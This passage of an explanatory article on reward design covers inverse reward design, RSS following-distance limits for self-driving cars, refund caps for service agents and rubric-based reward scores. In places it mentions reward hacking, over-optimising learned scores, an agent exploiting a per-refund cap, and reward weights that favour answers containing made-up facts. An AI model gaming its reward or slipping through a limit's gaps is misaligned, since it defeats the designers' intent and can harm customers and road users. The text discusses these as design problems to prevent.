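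The formula is poorly suited to decisions about risk because it infers how far apart two outcomes should score from how often people disagree about which is better. Suppose everyone prefers a parked car to a scratched bumper, and a scratched bumper to a death. Both comparisons are unanimous, so they give the order of the outcomes but not how much worse a death is than a scratch. A self-driving car's scoring function needs that information to weigh risks. Designers could ask people to compare gambles instead, but few people can reliably judge a one-in-a-million chance.

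Comparisons can also test a score someone has already written. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a score's preferences match a person's, so the second check gives a number. The measure can mislead the designer if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

A learned score needs testing as much as a written one. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to tell whether a learned score is right without already knowing the true utility function, though their checks can find some faults. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in experiments that a system can optimise a learned score too hard. Skalse and colleagues suggest in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* that learned scores may work better as aids to learning than as goals to optimise.

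### Treating the written score as evidence

A designer usually writes a score with certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should interpret the score in light of those situations, as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the goal itself.

Let w̃ be the written score and w a possible true one. The system works out

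P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃ | w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor is how likely a designer who wanted w would have been to write w̃. It is high if maximising w̃ in the training environment also does well by w. The system then plans cautiously, because several possible true scores may fit.

Suppose designers train a delivery car only on dry roads and never mention floods. Their written score is equally consistent with a true value of 0, −10 or −1,000 for driving through a flood. If the flooded route saves 5 points' worth of time, a car that follows the written score takes it, but a car that plans for the worst case takes the dry route because the flood could mean a net loss of 995 points.

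Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that approximate versions of this method can reduce side effects and reward hacking. Booth and colleagues' results support its starting point, because many of their participants' rewards worked in some layouts but not others. However, the method can be too cautious. A car that avoids everything its designers didn't consider might not drive past fresh roadworks or a new kind of bicycle. The car also has to recognise that a flood differs from a wet road.

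Later methods ask designers for more evidence of what they want. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate scoring function for each environment, and the method combines these into a range of likely true ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) searches for driving scenes that are likely to expose a fault, so the designer can revise the scoring function before anyone uses it. One scene that led to a crash was a nearly empty road with two other cars. In tests with a simulated designer, scenes chosen this way improved the scoring function more than random scenes or scenes that only looked difficult.

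### Limits that the score can't override

A designer can also put some actions off limits, whatever they would score. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, sets limits such as a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind responds after a time ρ, and may accelerate at a rate a until then. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

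Abouelazm and colleagues describe RSS as a layer on top of the car's planner. They found no leading reinforcement-learning system for driving that used it, although Waymo and PlusAI both describe safety checks on their planners' paths.

Designers also have to judge which numbers to use in a limit. If the designer assumes that the car in front can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the minimum distance in the example falls to 32 metres. That gap is too short if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², but other drivers are more likely to cut into a larger gap. The limit also depends on accurate data about the other car's position and speed.

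A limit on a customer-service agent has to cover the right quantity. If the software caps each refund at 150 dollars, the agent can still pay a persistent customer 150 dollars twice. Capping the total refunded to each customer prevents that.

### Rubrics and written principles

A designer who can't write a formula for a good reply may still be able to describe one. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of replies according to written principles, and used its choices to train a reward model. A rubric is more specific. It lists what a good reply to a particular request should contain, and a language model marks each item:

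score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, and cᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for a refund request gives 5 points for stating the policy correctly, 5 for making no false promise, 3 for offering a human agent and 1 for politeness. A reply that makes a false promise but meets the other three items scores 9/14, or 0.64. A curt reply that states the policy correctly and makes no false promise, but doesn't offer a human agent, scores 10/14, or 0.71. If the designer had given politeness a weight of 3, the reply with the false promise would have scored higher, 11/16 to 10/16. A rubric makes such trade-offs easy to inspect, but its score is still a weighted sum, so lesser items can together outweigh a serious failure.

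Gunjal and colleagues found in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that training on itemised rubrics produced better answers to medical questions than training on a single overall rating. Rubrics and principles can still leave gaps. ByteDance later added a separate penalty for false claims to OlaMind's reward, and Meituan's agent satisfied customers less when trained on written principles alone.

A judge can also score only what it can see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares people's ratings of videos with benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.78 for tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for patient-care tasks, where the force a robot puts on a patient's arm matters but doesn't show on video. Only two people rated the videos, and both had co-written the paper. The researchers expect models that judge from video to have the same problem, and recommend also giving the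 models measurements such as speed.

Knox and colleagues' third check also works for service agents if an immediate transfer to a human replaces the parked car. With OlaMind's published weights, a perfect reply scores 6.2 and one with a made-up fact scores 3.2. Suppose a reply that only transfers the customer scores 4. Answering then scores higher on average unless more than 73% of the answers contain a made-up fact. For a transfer to score higher whenever the chance of a made-up fact is above 1%, the penalty would have to be about 220 instead of 3. ByteDance's penalty did reduce false claims, because an accurate answer scores more than a false one, but it gives the agent little reason to transfer the customer when it is unsure of the answer.
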